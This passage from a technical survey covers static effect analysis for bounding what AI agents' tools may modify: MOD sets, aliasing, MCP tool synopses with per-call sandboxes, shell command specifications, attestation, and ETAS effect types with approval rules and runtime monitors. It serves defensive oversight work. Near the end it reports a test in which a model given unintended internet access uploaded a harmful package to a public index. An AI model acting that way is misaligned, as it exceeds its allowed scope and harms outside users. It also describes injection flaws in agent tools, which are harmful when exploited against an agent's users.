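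An analyser that finds such a check in the code can report `file:notes/*`. If it finds none and the version is unknown, then to be sound it must report every file ending in `.md` that the account can write, or every file the account can write if links may exist. Two lines of checking code can therefore shrink the bound from a whole disk to one folder. A harness can also run the check itself at call time, when it knows the argument.

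### Two names for one resource

Links are a form of *aliasing*, where two names refer to one resource. Suppose `notes/latest.md` is a link to `notes/2.4.md`. A call to `publish_notes("latest")` then overwrites the notes for 2.4, although its computed set contains only `file:notes/latest.md`. A harness that compared only names would let another tool read `notes/2.4.md` at the same time, and that tool might get a mix of old and new text.

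Aliases often come from parameters passed by reference, which give a function access to the caller's variable instead of a copy. Course notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison give an example where the basic equation fails for this reason. A main program passes the global variable `g` to function `a`, which passes it to `b`, which sets its parameter to zero. The sets computed for `a` and `b` list only each function's own parameters, even though both functions modify `g`.

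Banning's solution, published in 1979, was to handle modifications and aliases separately. The analyser first computes MOD sets as though no aliases existed. It then works out which names may refer to the same variable inside each function, and adds to each MOD set the aliases of its members. Myers independently reached the same results and was finishing his report when Banning's paper appeared.

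The second step must not combine aliases from different calls. In Wisconsin's longer example, one call makes two parameters aliases of each other, while a different call makes the first of them an alias of a global variable. Chaining these facts would give the wrong result that writing to the second parameter may change the global variable. No single call makes both true, so the correct set leaves the variable out. Likewise, if `notes/latest.md` pointed to the 2.3 notes in March and to the 2.4 notes in May, the notes for 2.3 and 2.4 were never the same file.

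An analyser that knows nothing about aliases has to assume that any parameter might be any global variable, so it loses most of its precision. Pointers are harder to analyse than reference parameters because an assignment can create a new alias while a function is running. File systems are more like pointers in this respect. The release assistant's `run_command` could create a link at any time, so an alias table that was right at the start of a session could be wrong an hour later.

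### Indirect calls and merged branches

The equation requires a list of the functions that each function calls, but some code chooses which function to call only as it runs. For example, the release team might let each product choose its own renderer in a settings file. The analyser then has to take the union of the changes that every possible renderer may make, so if one of them uploads images to a server, every product's notes appear to involve an upload.

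Weihl (1980), in *Interprocedural Data Flow Analysis in the Presence of Pointers*, proved that finding exactly which functions a variable may hold is PSPACE-hard, so in practice any method that is exact for every program will be very slow on some of them. Compiler writers accepted less precise results, and Cooper and Kennedy mention a 1992 method that gives up some precision to build the list of calls in effectively linear time.

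Branches cause a more ordinary loss of precision. The computed set for `publish_notes` includes the announcement on every call, as the tool's footprint does. The analyser also loses track of which value each branch sets. For example, a version of the tool might have a `dry_run` option. It would set the channel to "test" if the option is on and to "subscribers" otherwise, then call `notify(channel)`. The analyser keeps both values where the two branches meet, so it would report that even a dry run may notify the subscribers.

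Unlike a compiler, a harness has the actual arguments before the call runs. If `dry_run` is on, it can repeat the analysis with that value fixed, discard the other branch and report only `message:test`. This works for conditions that depend on the arguments. To discard the announcement when the notes aren't new, the harness would have to check the disk and rule out anyone deleting the file before the call reached that line.

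Precision also suffers if the analyser confuses one call with another. Both `publish_notes` and another tool that messages a test channel may call `notify`. If the analyser follows a path that enters `notify` from one caller and returns to the other, it will mix up their channels. Reps, Horwitz and Sagiv showed in *Precise Interprocedural Dataflow Analysis via Graph Reachability* how to exclude such impossible paths efficiently for a large class of problems. Their method requires the set of tracked facts to be finite, and merging two sets of facts before a step must give the same result as merging them after it.

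### Describing modified data by its path

Classic MOD analysis works on named variables. Much of the data in modern programs has no name, because programs create objects as they run and reach them by following references. *Purity and Side Effect Analysis for Java Programs* (Sălcianu and Rinard, 2005) describes the objects a method changes by the chains of references that lead to them.

Their example is a list of points, each with an *x* and a *y* coordinate. The method `flipAll` swaps the two coordinates of every point. The analysis reports that it may modify

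`list.head.next*.data.(x|y)`

This is a *regular expression*, a compact way to describe a set of strings. It covers every location reached by going from the list to its first cell, moving to the next cell any number of times, taking the point stored there, and choosing either coordinate. The set excludes the links between cells, so a compiler that knew the list was non-empty before the call can rely on its being non-empty afterwards. It could not do so if the analysis had reported only that "the list may change".

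The analyser builds these expressions from a graph of the objects that a method handles. It separates objects that the method creates from those that existed before the call, and records which fields the method writes. The paths from the parameters to the written fields give the expression. Because there could be any number of objects, one node represents all the objects that a given line of code creates. This keeps the graph finite and ensures that the iteration stops. Calls work much as in the MOD equation. The analyser computes one result per method, with placeholders for what the caller supplies, and fills them in at each call.

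A method is *pure* if it modifies nothing that existed before the call. The method `sumX`, which adds up the *x* coordinates in a list, is pure even though it changes an iterator's state at each step, because it created the iterator itself. Earlier checkers that forbade all writes would have rejected it. A tool's temporary files should not be exempt in the same way, because other programs can read them while they exist.

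Sălcianu and Rinard ran the analysis on ten benchmark programs and their library code. It classified between 53% and 63% of all methods in each program as pure, and took less than eight seconds per program. Among methods in the programs' own code, the share ranged from 31% to 89%. The analysis may fail to recognise some pure methods, so these figures are lower bounds if it is sound.

In another experiment, the analysis was not fully sound. The researchers analysed methods that check whether a data structure is in a consistent state, which programmers expect to have no side effects. These methods call others, such as `equals` and `hashCode`, on whatever objects the structure contains, and the analyser couldn't determine what those objects would be. The researchers told it to assume that such methods change nothing, although some store a computed value for reuse. The analyser's reports named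 the fields involved, so the researchers could check the reported writes by hand. They concluded that all of them were caching of this kind and accepted the loss of soundness.

When a program calls code that the analyser can't read, the analysis assumes that the code may modify anything reachable from the objects it receives. A tool that contacts a mail service presents a similar problem, but the service can also reach its own data, which the tool never passed to it. In *Precise Interprocedural Side-Effect Analysis*, Geffken, Saffrich and Thiemann later combined aliases and side effects in a single representation, but unreadable code remains a problem for any method that works by reading code.

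### The theoretical limit

Some of the imprecision is unavoidable. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property of behavior, as opposed to a property of its text. The only exceptions are properties that all programs have or that none have.

Suppose a script runs an arbitrary program in a simulation that can't touch real files, and then overwrites the release notes. The script can change the notes if and only if the program finishes. An analyser that could always tell whether such scripts can change the notes would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable. The same argument rules out an exact analyser for any other action the script might take after running the program, such as sending a message.

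Despite Rice's theorem, an analyser can be right about many programs, or sound about all of them. *Abstract Interpretation-Based Static Analysis* (Urban, 2025) presents sound approximation as the response to the theorem. MOD analysis approximates by treating every path through the code as possible. On that assumption, Myers could quickly compute the best possible answer for a simple language. His method's errors come from paths that can't occur, such as a branch whose condition is never true. Another response is to change the language. In the type-and-effect systems of *Types and Effects* (Lucassen, 1987), every expression has a declared or inferred effect.

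### What real analysers leave out

Practical tools fall short of soundness because many languages let a program run code that isn't visible in its text. JavaScript's `eval` executes a string as code. Java's *reflection* lets a program look up a method by name at runtime and call it. The string or name may come from a file or a network, so the only sound assumption is that the call might do anything.

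In 2015, a group of program-analysis researchers, including Benjamin Livshits and Anders Møller, named the usual compromise *soundiness*. A *soundy* analyser covers all possible behaviour for most of the language but deliberately skips a few difficult features. For example, it may treat `eval` as doing nothing unless it can work out the string in advance. In *In Defense of Soundiness*, the researchers write that they know of no realistic whole-program analyser that avoids such choices.

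The skipped features are common. Almost all large JavaScript programs contain `eval`, according to the manifesto. Its table of ignored features lists the consequences by language. In Java, ignoring reflection can hide much of a program from the analyser, and ignoring calls into other languages can hide side effects. If the release team's renderer loaded a plug-in by name, a soundy analyser might still report that the renderer writes only `file:notes/{version}.md`, even if the plug-in changed something else.

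The manifesto defends the practice by arguing that many users don't need soundness. A bug finder that misses some bugs is still useful, and so is an editor that fails to suggest a name. That defence doesn't extend to a harness that skips the approval prompt because a set looks harmless, since an entry missing from the set means a change that nobody approved. Analysers written for agents' tools have the same problem. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026), static analysis missed seven deliberately vulnerable JavaScript servers that the researchers' tool identified once it ran them in a sandbox.

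An analyser meant to supply bounds could instead report every feature it skips and assume that the skipped code can change anything the account running it can change. The manifesto argues that this makes results too imprecise to use, which is probably right for one large program with `eval` in its core. But a harness needs a separate bound for each tool. A tool that uses `eval` would get a useless bound and trigger a prompt at every call, while simple tools would keep their narrow bounds.

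The manifesto also calls for researchers to compare an analyser's results with what programs do when they run. A team can do this for its own tools by recording each call's writes and checking them against the computed set, although finding no writes outside the set can't prove that it is complete.

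## Analysing the code of agents' tools

A release team can analyse the tools it wrote itself, but most agents also use tools from other suppliers. Adam and colleagues at Brown University have proposed a way for those suppliers to pass the results of an analysis on to the user. Because plain-language descriptions can be wrong, as Shi and colleagues found, the Brown group would instead base safety checks on a *synopsis*, a summary of a tool's effects that a program computes from the tool's code. The client would compare the synopsis with the user's policy before every call. The analysis would not use language models, because the group wants it to be deterministic.

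### Computing a synopsis

The analyser has to recognise the points where code affects something outside itself. At the lowest level, very different effects look the same. On Unix-like systems, a program uses the `write` request to save a file, send data over a network connection or pass data to another program, so a client would learn very little from a list of `write` requests.

Adam and colleagues instead annotate functions in popular libraries, whose purpose is clearer. Their prototype analyses Rust code and classifies `std::fs::write` as a file-system write and `TcpStream::write` as a network write. Most tools rely on a few such libraries, so a limited set of annotations covers many tools. If a tool contacts the operating system directly, outside any annotated function, the analyser should either reject the tool or assume a very broad effect.

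The analyser also needs a data-flow graph of the tool, which shows how values pass from one operation to the next. The analyser starts at the function that handles the tool call, follows the graph, and collects every annotated function it can reach. As in the MOD equation, an effect deep inside a helper function counts as an effect of the tool.

The group's example is `write_file`, the tool that saves a file and also sends the size of the content to a metrics module. Its synopsis has three entries:

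| Argument | Effect it can influence |
|---|---|
| `path` | File-system write |
| `content` | File-system write |
| `content` | Network write |

The last entry exposes the metrics message, so a client whose policy forbids network traffic for proprietary code can refuse the call.

A synopsis is coarser than a footprint because it lists kinds of effect but no resources. The last entry doesn't show where the tool sends data, or that it sends only the size of the content. A synopsis of `publish_notes` would show that `version` influences file-system and network writes, without mentioning the notes folder or the subscribers. A synopsis is enough for some tools. For example, the server that offers `write_file` also has a `workflow` tool that only draws up a plan. Its synopsis contains no external effects, so a client can allow the tool under any policy.

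### Checking that writes go through a sandbox

Suppose the user's policy allows writes only inside a folder called `workspace`. Because the model supplies the path when it makes the call, an analyser that covers every possible execution must assume that `write_file` can write anywhere. A client that has only the synopsis must refuse the call even if the `path` argument is inside the folder, since the synopsis doesn't establish that the tool writes only to that path.

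Adam and colleagues therefore ask developers to put a small sandbox around each operation that has an effect. In the prototype, most of these sandboxes are thin replacements for library functions. The replacement for a file write takes the client's rules as an extra argument, checks the actual path against them just before writing, and fails if they forbid the write. The client sends a separate configuration with each call. A single sandbox around the whole server wouldn't work, because the server may be handling several requests at once for users with different policies.

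This makes the client rely on developers it doesn't trust for part of its protection. A developer might forget a sandbox, or install one and never pass it the client's configuration. To catch such mistakes, the analyser goes through the data-flow graph a second time to check that no effect bypasses the sandboxes and that no instruction could alter the configuration on its way to them. The synopsis lists sandboxed effects separately from plain ones, so the client can tell which effects it can restrict.

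In the group's revised version of `write_file`, the file write goes through a sandbox but the metrics message doesn't. A client can now allow the tool for an open-source project and confine its file writes to `workspace`. The client must still refuse the tool for proprietary code, because the metrics message is an unprotected network write.

For file writes, this lets the client choose which files the code may change instead of having to determine which ones it might change. The analyser only has to verify that every write passes through a check against the permitted set. Writes then stay within that set as long as the sandbox library works correctly and the server runs the code that the analyser examined.

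### The experiment

The Brown group tested the prototype on one Rust server that provides tools for programming assistants. They recorded sessions in which two small Claude models used the server without protection, then replayed the recordings under four mechanisms. Each of the three scenarios had an *intended* variant, with only effects the user wanted, and a *divergent* variant, in which a small change led to an unwanted effect.

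- In the `.env` scenario, a developer asks the agent to test a network connection, save an access key in a project file called `.env`, and add instructions to `.bashrc`, the user's shell configuration. In the divergent variant, the model guesses the wrong folder for the key.
- In the sensitive-code scenario, a developer works on an open-source library and a proprietary application through the same server. The divergent variant uses a version of the server to which the researchers had added the hidden metrics message.
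- In the `git push` scenario, the agent copies a `.env` file into a project and later publishes the project on GitHub. The file contains harmless settings in the intended variant and a secret key in the divergent one.

The table compares four mechanisms: no protection, a sandbox with one fixed policy around the whole server, static detection using synopses alone, and a hybrid of synopses and small sandboxes. Each cell gives the result for the intended variant, then for the divergent one. The correct result is always "allowed, blocked".

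| Mechanism | `.env` file | Sensitive code | `git push` | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Allowed, allowed | Allowed, allowed | Allowed, allowed | 3 of 6 |
| Fixed sandbox | Blocked, blocked | Allowed, allowed | Allowed, allowed | 3 of 6 |
| Static detection | Blocked, blocked | Allowed, blocked | Allowed, blocked | 5 of 6 |
| Hybrid | Allowed, blocked | Allowed, blocked | Allowed, blocked | 6 of 6 |

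The fixed sandbox blocked the intended `.env` session because its policy forbids changes to files like `.bashrc`. That is usually sensible, but here the user had asked for the change. The sandbox also let both network leaks through because it couldn't detect when the data had become sensitive.

Static detection stopped every divergent session. Its only mistake was to block the intended `.env` session, where it refused every write because it couldn't guarantee that the writes would go to permitted paths. The set of files that the tool might change was sound but far too large. Similarly, if a rule allowed the release assistant to write only in the notes folder, a client using static detection alone would refuse every call to `publish_notes`, including the legitimate ones. If the team relaxed the rule to allow any file write, the client would also accept a call that overwrote the home page.

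Even a correct block can be broader than necessary. Once the secret key appeared in the `git push` scenario, static detection blocked all shell commands. The hybrid could instead hide the `.env` file from the command and let the agent publish the rest of the project.

The test covered only six sessions on one server, which can show that the mechanism works as designed but not how often it would block legitimate calls in practice. Because the researchers replayed recorded sessions, no model had a chance to react to a refusal, for example by trying another tool. The prototype received its policies from an "oracle", a stand-in that supplied suitable rules for each prompt. A real system would have to get them from the user or another model, either of which could get them wrong. The hybrid's advantage over static detection depends on developers rewriting their tools to use the sandboxes.

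### Python and JavaScript

Adam and colleagues attribute part of their analyser's reliability to Rust, whose strict types and encapsulation make effects easier to classify. Most MCP servers use other languages. Python, JavaScript and TypeScript account for nearly 80% of the servers collected for *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026). Dynamic features such as `eval` make a sound analysis of these languages much harder, and the Brown group expects an analyser for them to reject more harmless calls.

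A test in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* provides weak evidence of this difficulty. The static part of the paper's toolkit flagged both Python servers but missed all seven JavaScript servers. The dynamic part, which runs a server in a container, sends it hostile inputs and monitors its system calls, flagged all nine.

The static part only searches for keywords and text patterns, such as `subprocess.run`, and doesn't yet support JavaScript. It scored 0 out of 7 because of this missing feature, so the score isn't evidence about the limits of program analysis. The dynamic result is also less impressive than it looks, because five of the seven JavaScript servers received exactly the same risk score, although their flaws ranged from a deceptive package name to outdated dependencies. The monitor was probably reacting to something these servers have in common, such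 as how they start up.

Hou and colleagues provide a better test. Their analyser, MCP-BiFlow, traces data through Python, JavaScript and TypeScript servers to find paths from a caller's arguments to sensitive operations such as running a command or opening a file. It found 30 of 32 publicly known flaws. The best of four existing analysers found 11, and CodeQL, a widely used general-purpose analyser, found one with its default queries.

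Much of the difference comes from working out where each tool's code begins. Of 100 JavaScript and TypeScript projects the researchers inspected, 44 sent all calls through a general handler, which uses the tool's name to pick the right function. An analyser that starts from this handler can attribute one tool's effects to all the others. MCP-BiFlow separates the handler's branches and analyses each tool on its own. Switching this step off reduced the number of confirmed problems from 424 to 287 in a set of manually reviewed findings from real servers.

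Finding 30 of 32 flaws is a good result for a bug finder, but a bound on what a call may change must cover every possible change. Both misses were in JavaScript. In one, the code unpacked an object directly into a function's parameters. In the other, data passed into a function that the code had given to a loop. Hou and colleagues add that functions chosen by name or generated at runtime can also defeat the analysis. MCP-BiFlow also uses a language model to settle ambiguous cases, so it isn't the deterministic procedure that the Brown group wants. It looks only for dangerous flows of data. If a tool always appends to the same log file, no argument determines where it writes, so there is no dangerous flow for MCP-BiFlow to report.

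A tool's apparent purpose can be misleading. In one text-editing server, the command for viewing a path inserts that path into a shell command when the path is a folder. Because a path can contain text that the shell interprets as further commands, a call that appears only to read may change anything the server's account can write.

### Shell commands

An analyser for Rust or Python can detect that a tool starts a shell command, but the command is a separate program, often in another language. Adam and colleagues' static analysis does not examine that program and makes worst-case assumptions about its effects. Their prototype therefore runs each such command in a temporary copy of the file system and checks the writes when the command exits.

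The shell also makes it hard to predict what a command will modify. In *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues attribute this to the shell's reliance on external programs and state, and to its dynamic expansion of text. Before running `rm -rf dist/*`, for example, the shell replaces `dist/*` with the names of whatever the folder contains at that moment.

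To predict what a script does, an analyser needs a specification of each command the script uses. People have mostly written these specifications by hand. *Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025) automates the writing by running each command under many different conditions, without examining its internals.

Caruca first gives the command's manual page to a language model, which lists the available flags and the type of each argument. The model has no other role. A generator then produces valid uses of the command with up to four flags and pairs each with different starting conditions. A path might lead to a file, an empty folder, a folder with something in it, or nothing at all. For `rm`, the standard command for deleting files, this gives about 8.7 million combinations. Caruca runs each one in an isolated copy of the file system, records the system calls (the command's requests to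 the operating system), and compares the files before and after. The starting conditions become the *precondition*, and the observed changes become the effects, or *postcondition*. The results for `rm` amount to this:

| What is at the path | `rm path` | `rm -r path` | `rm -rf path` |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file | Deletes it | Deletes it | Deletes it |
| A folder | Fails | Deletes it and its contents | Deletes it and its contents |
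| Nothing | Fails | Fails | Succeeds without deleting anything |

With such a table, a harness could inspect the path just before a call and determine what the command would delete, provided nothing else changed the path in the meantime.

Lamprou and colleagues compared Caruca's output with handwritten specifications for 60 commands and found it correct for 59. The exception was `git`, which needs an existing repository that Caruca cannot create. Many of these specifications concern whether a script optimiser can divide a command's work among several processors, which has little to do with the resources the command changes. The most relevant specifications come from Shseer, a bug finder that relies on descriptions of how commands alter files, and Caruca matched all 18 of them.

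The specifications' coverage of real use is less clear. The researchers collected 666,468 uses of commands from scripts on GitHub, and Caruca had tried 10% of them. The figure rises to 97.78% if differences in details such as flag order, path names and the wording of text arguments are ignored. Most of the increase comes from treating text arguments as interchangeable. That is reasonable for `echo`, which prints its text, but not for `xargs`, which can run its text as a command. When the researchers did this only for commands that print or filter text, Caruca covered 236,048 uses, or about 35%.

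Caruca's specifications summarise a finite number of runs, so they are not sound bounds. It doesn't vary environment variables, which many programs use for their settings, and it records effects on files but not on remote systems.

Code analysis also can't determine in general what the release assistant's `make docs` may modify, because that depends on the project's build file. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a proposal for approving coding agents' actions, points out that the same command can have different effects in different workspaces. A specification of `make` would have to include everything that any build file could cause it to do.

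A team also cannot reliably collect an agent's commands in advance. *Skills* are documents that teach an agent how to do a task, often with sample commands. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) compared these samples with the commands an agent ran while following the documents, and found that the agent almost never used a sample unchanged. Analysing the samples can still reveal dangerous instructions, but the harness has to analyse the actual command when the agent requests it.

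### How many servers reach these limits

In *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) scanned the code of 2,562 MCP servers for calls to four groups of sensitive functions. The scan gives an idea of how often tools do things that code analysis doesn't cover well.

| Kind of function | Servers using it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Network, such as sending web requests | 1,438 | 56% |
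| System, such as starting other programs | 1,237 | 48% |
| File, such as opening or writing a file | 613 | 24% |
| Memory, such as loading native libraries | 25 | 1% |

Almost half of the servers used system functions. Many of these servers would get very loose bounds, because an analyser usually has to assume the worst about any other program that a tool starts. The share is only a rough measure of the problem, because the system group includes harmless operations such as reading an environment variable. The scan also skipped third-party libraries, so it missed servers that start programs or write files only through a library.

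The counts don't separate reading from writing. A server that only downloads weather data falls into the same network group as one that deletes cloud storage. The counts show which kinds of resource a server's code can reach, but not how many servers can change them.

A newer study, *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), found file access to be more common, with some file-system capability in 44.3% of the 4,806 servers it labelled using a language model. In 16.4% of all the servers, the model detected such a capability even though it hadn't classified the server as a file-system tool. Such access can be legitimate, since a note-taking tool, for example, has good reason to save files. The two studies' methods differ too much for the increase from 24% to show that servers now use files more often. Li and colleagues looked for particular functions in the code, while the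 newer study worked from summaries of the tools, counted any tool that accepts a file path, and covered only servers that the researchers could start on their own machines.

Huang and colleagues define a tool's *reach* in almost the same way as a may-modify set with unknown arguments:

Reach(*t*) = ⋃ *E*(*t*, *a*), taken over every *a* in *A*(*t*)

Here *E*(*t*, *a*) contains the files that tool *t* reads or writes when called with arguments *a*, and *A*(*t*) contains the arguments that an attacker could induce the agent to supply. Unlike the full may-modify set, the reach therefore includes files that are only read and ignores arguments that the attacker cannot influence. The researchers suggest adding a field to MCP for each tool's permitted file scope, which clients could then enforce. AgentBound, which has a similar aim, generates permission manifests for MCP servers.

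File access may not be the main concern for most tools. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) sorted tools by their main function and found that 44.4% operate a platform, 6.1% access files and 5.0% run terminal commands. When the platform is a web service, the tool's code contains little more than a request to an address. Adam and colleagues' prototype can restrict which domains a tool contacts, but it can't distinguish reading a post on a social network from publishing one if both requests go to the same domain.

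### Code on someone else's server

A synopsis is useful only if it describes the code that runs. Users can check this for a server they build and install themselves. For a remote server, they must trust the supplier that the synopsis describes the running program and that the program hasn't changed since. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that the protocol gives clients no built-in way to verify that a tool's implementation is the one they originally approved.

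Adam and colleagues' design therefore requires *remote attestation*, in which hardware provides evidence of what software it is running. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of such systems, describes the usual procedure. The processor runs the program in a protected area of memory and produces a *measurement*, a cryptographic value that identifies the program's code. It signs the measurement and sends it to the client. The client verifies the signature, for example through a service run by the processor's manufacturer, and compares the measurement with a trusted reference value.

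Someone has to audit the source code and compile it to produce that reference value. Most users lack the time and skill, though experts could do it for them and publish the results. To support the Brown group's proposal, an auditor would also run the effect analysis and publish the synopsis with the measurement. The supplier would have to show the auditor its code and repeat the process after each update, but could keep the code closed to everyone else. If the server downloads part of its code while running, which *MCP-38* lists as a risk, a measurement taken at startup doesn't cover that part.

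Some products use "attested" for a weaker assurance than a hardware measurement, which identifies the code a server runs. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a system from the company Enclawed in which a server publishes a signed document stating its identity and the sensitivity of the data it may handle. The client checks the signature before using the server and allows only the tools on a preset list. This can keep an agent away from an unknown server or a tool for deleting mail, but Metere acknowledges that it doesn't prevent an approved server from misbehaving within the listed tools.

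## Writing agents in languages that record effects

An analyser that reads finished code has to work out what each function may change. Some programming languages record this in a function's type, alongside the values it accepts and returns, and their compilers reject code that does more than its type allows. If a team writes its agents, tools and workflows in one such language, the compiler can work out what the whole system may do, including agents that start other agents. In the release assistant, for example, the sub-agent behind `delegate` has a tool for updating tickets, so its type would include that effect. Anything that calls `delegate` would inherit the effect, so the assistant's type would show that it may update tickets even though it has no ticket-updating tool itself.

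### Types that carry effects

A *type-and-effect system* gives every expression a type, which describes its value, and an effect, which describes what evaluating it may do. Lucassen and Gifford (1988), in *Polymorphic Effect Systems*, used one to determine which parts of a program a parallel computer could safely reorder. The compiler derives statements of the form

Γ ⊢ *e* : τ ! ε

This means that if the variables have the types listed in Γ, then the expression *e* returns a value of type τ and has at most the effects in the set ε. For the sub-agent's tool, the statement might be

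*id* : number, *text* : string ⊢ update_ticket(*id*, *text*) : unit ! {write tickets}

where *unit* is the type of a call that returns nothing of interest.

Defining a function has no effects, but the function's type records the effects of its body as a *latent effect*. *Polymorphic Effect System* (Bastin and Koukoutos, 2015) describes a call as unpacking this latent effect. The effect of a call is therefore the union of the latent effect and any effects of evaluating the function and its arguments.

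The MOD equation also takes a union over calls, but it needs a list of the functions that each call might reach. Lucassen surveyed the methods available in 1987 and found that they all relied on such a list, which a compiler can only approximate when a program passes functions as values. Agents constantly use functions as values, because the harness gives the model a set of tools and the model chooses one at run time. Latent effects are recorded in each tool's type, so the compiler needs only the types of the tools.

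The same idea helps with the release team's renderers, which each product selects in a settings file. If the team declared that a renderer may only write notes, the compiler would reject one that uploads images, and the bound for the other products would stay narrow. Developers have to declare some effects themselves, but Lucassen argues that this lets the compiler solve an exact verification problem instead of making an estimate. The effects are still approximate, because Lucassen's system doesn't let them depend on values known only at run time. An `if` statement, for example, gets the effects of both branches.

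### A repository reviewer in ETAS

*ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this technique to agents. Its language, also called ETAS, has built-in declarations for tools, agents and *flows*, which are functions that combine tools and agents with ordinary code. A program affects the outside world by performing a named operation, such as `Repo.apply`, which applies a patch to a code repository. Each signature includes an *effect row*, a list of the operations that may reach the caller without being intercepted.

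In the main example, a model reviews a code change and proposes a patch, then a person decides whether to approve it. The table goes through the example's main lines in order.

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `tool read_source(path: string) → string ![Repo.read]` | Declares a tool that takes a path and returns text. The row after `!` allows it to read the repository. |
| `spec ReviewOnly = +Agentic.infer & +Repo.read` | Defines a rule that permits only model queries and repository reads. |
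| `spec ApprovedApply = Approval.request >> Repo.apply` | Defines a rule that every write needs an earlier request for approval. |
| `@tools([read_source])` | Lists the tools that the model may call in the agent declared next. |
| `agent Reviewer(diff: string) → Patch ![Repo.read] ~ ReviewOnly` | Declares an agent that takes a code change and returns a patch. The `~` attaches the rule. |
| `flow apply(p: Patch) → unit ![Approval.request, Repo.apply] ~ ApprovedApply` | Declares a flow that may ask for approval and write to the repository. |
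| `if perform Approval.request(p) { perform Repo.apply(p); }` | Asks a person about the patch and applies it only if the answer is yes. |
| `let DryRun = handler { Repo.apply(p) ⇒ { resume; } }` | Defines a replacement for the write that does nothing and lets the program continue. |
| `let p = Reviewer.run(args[0])` | Runs the reviewer on the change that the user supplied. |
| `apply(p) with DryRun` | Runs the approval flow with the replacement in force. |

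The body of `Reviewer` only builds a prompt and queries the model, but the model may call `read_source`, so the agent's row includes `Repo.read`. The generated harness checks the name of each proposed tool against the `@tools` list and validates the arguments before running it. These checks limit the agent to reading, even if the model proposes another action.

`DryRun` is a *handler*, which gives an operation a different meaning within one part of a program. It applies only to the call in the last line, so the team can switch to real writes by deleting `with DryRun`, without changing `apply`. Previews are easy to get wrong when each program implements its own. Tan and colleagues cite a 2024 bug report about aider, a coding agent, in which the option to show proposed changes also modified the files. Using the dry-run option as well left the files unchanged but produced no patch to look at.

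### Requests that a handler intercepts

A handler removes the operations it intercepts from the effect row, because they no longer reach the caller. If a block of code has row ε, and a handler intercepts the operations *H* and may perform the operations ε_h itself, the row of the combination is

(ε \ *H*) ∪ ε_h

In the example, the row for `apply` contains both `Approval.request` and `Repo.apply`, but the row for `apply(p) with DryRun` contains only `Approval.request`. The second row is a good estimate of what the dry run may change, since the dry run doesn't modify the repository. That row doesn't show what the same code would do without the `DryRun` handler.

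ETAS therefore keeps a separate *request summary*, which describes the possible sequences of operations that the code requests, including any that a handler intercepts. The summary for `apply` contains two sequences: an approval request alone, and an approval request followed by a write. For code with summary *A* inside a handler whose own requests have summary *A*_h, the combined summary is

pref(*A* ∥ *A*_h*)

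The ∥ interleaves the two sets of requests, the star lets the handler run any number of times, and *pref* adds every sequence that stops early. `DryRun` makes no requests of its own, so the write stays in the summary. The compiler checks summaries rather than rows against rules such as `ReviewOnly`.

Tan and colleagues describe two small edits that only the summary catches:

- A developer adds a write to `Reviewer` and wraps it in `DryRun`. The agent's row is still `Repo.read`, but its summary now contains a write, which `ReviewOnly` forbids.
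- A developer moves the write in `apply` above the request for approval. The row doesn't change because it has no order, but the summary now starts with a write, which `ApprovedApply` forbids.

The reordered write is the stronger argument for keeping summaries, because a row can't show that a write comes before its approval, with or without a handler. The compiler would report the reviewer's error if someone later removed the handler, since `Repo.apply` would then appear in the reviewer's row.

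Despite its name, `ApprovedApply` requires the program only to request approval, not to receive it, so the program also needs the `if`. It also permits any number of writes after one request, so a flow that requested approval for one patch and then applied ten would satisfy it. ETAS therefore relies on the *host*, the trusted software that carries out operations, to check the actual arguments just before each write, including whether the path is allowed and whether the person consented to that particular patch.

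### Proofs, monitors and tests

The compiler accepts a program if every sequence in the summary obeys the rule, and rejects it if every sequence breaks the rule. If only some sequences break it, the compiler accepts the program but keeps a *monitor*, a small state machine that follows the requests as the program runs. For example, one branch of a flow might ask for approval before writing, while the other writes first. The compiler can't determine which branch will run, so if the program requests a write before asking for approval, the monitor stops it before the write happens.

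Tan and colleagues prove that rows and summaries cover everything a program does. For any run of a program with row ε and summary *A*,

commits(*t*) ⊆ ε and reqs(*t*) ∈ Pref(*L*(*A*))

where *t* is the record of the run so far. The first part means that every operation the host carried out appears in the row, so the row is a sound estimate. The second means that the requests so far form the beginning of some sequence in the summary. A further theorem covers the rules about order. With a monitor wherever the compiler couldn't settle the question, no run makes a sequence of requests that its rule forbids. These results hold for any reply from the model that has the expected type.

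The proofs assume that every effect on the outside world goes through a declared operation and that the host does nothing beyond the operation it reports. Tan and colleagues mention an incident that shows why such assumptions matter. In a cybersecurity test that Anthropic reported, the instructions to Claude Mythos 5 described a simulation with no internet access. A setup mistake gave the model access anyway, and it uploaded a harmful package to a public software index, which affected outside users. An ETAS handler could simulate publication safely only if the agent had no other route to the internet.

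To test the checks, the researchers wrote a coding agent called Nomo in ETAS and examined the part that decides which files to read or search. They supplied the model's replies and the tools' results themselves. All ten scenarios ended as expected, with four finishing normally and six ending in a refusal at the right point. The researchers also gave the compiler six small programs, and it accepted the two valid ones and rejected the four with deliberate errors, which included a reordered write and a forbidden write inside a handler. The compiler was stricter about the forbidden write than the formal rules require. The formal summary allows for the program stopping before it makes the request, so under those rules the compiler might have left only a monitor to catch the write. It rejected the program because it could establish that the request was certain.

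These tests show that the checks work as designed on small cases, but not how often larger programs would need monitors or how much wider their rows would be than the changes they make.

Rows and rules can also stay fixed while a model rewrites an agent's code. In another experiment, a model revised a question-answering agent over five rounds, and the compiler checked each version before it ran. Accuracy rose from 69.9% to 78.9%. The experiment measured how well the agent answered, so it provides little evidence on how often the checks stopped a harmful revision.

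### Checking programs that the model writes

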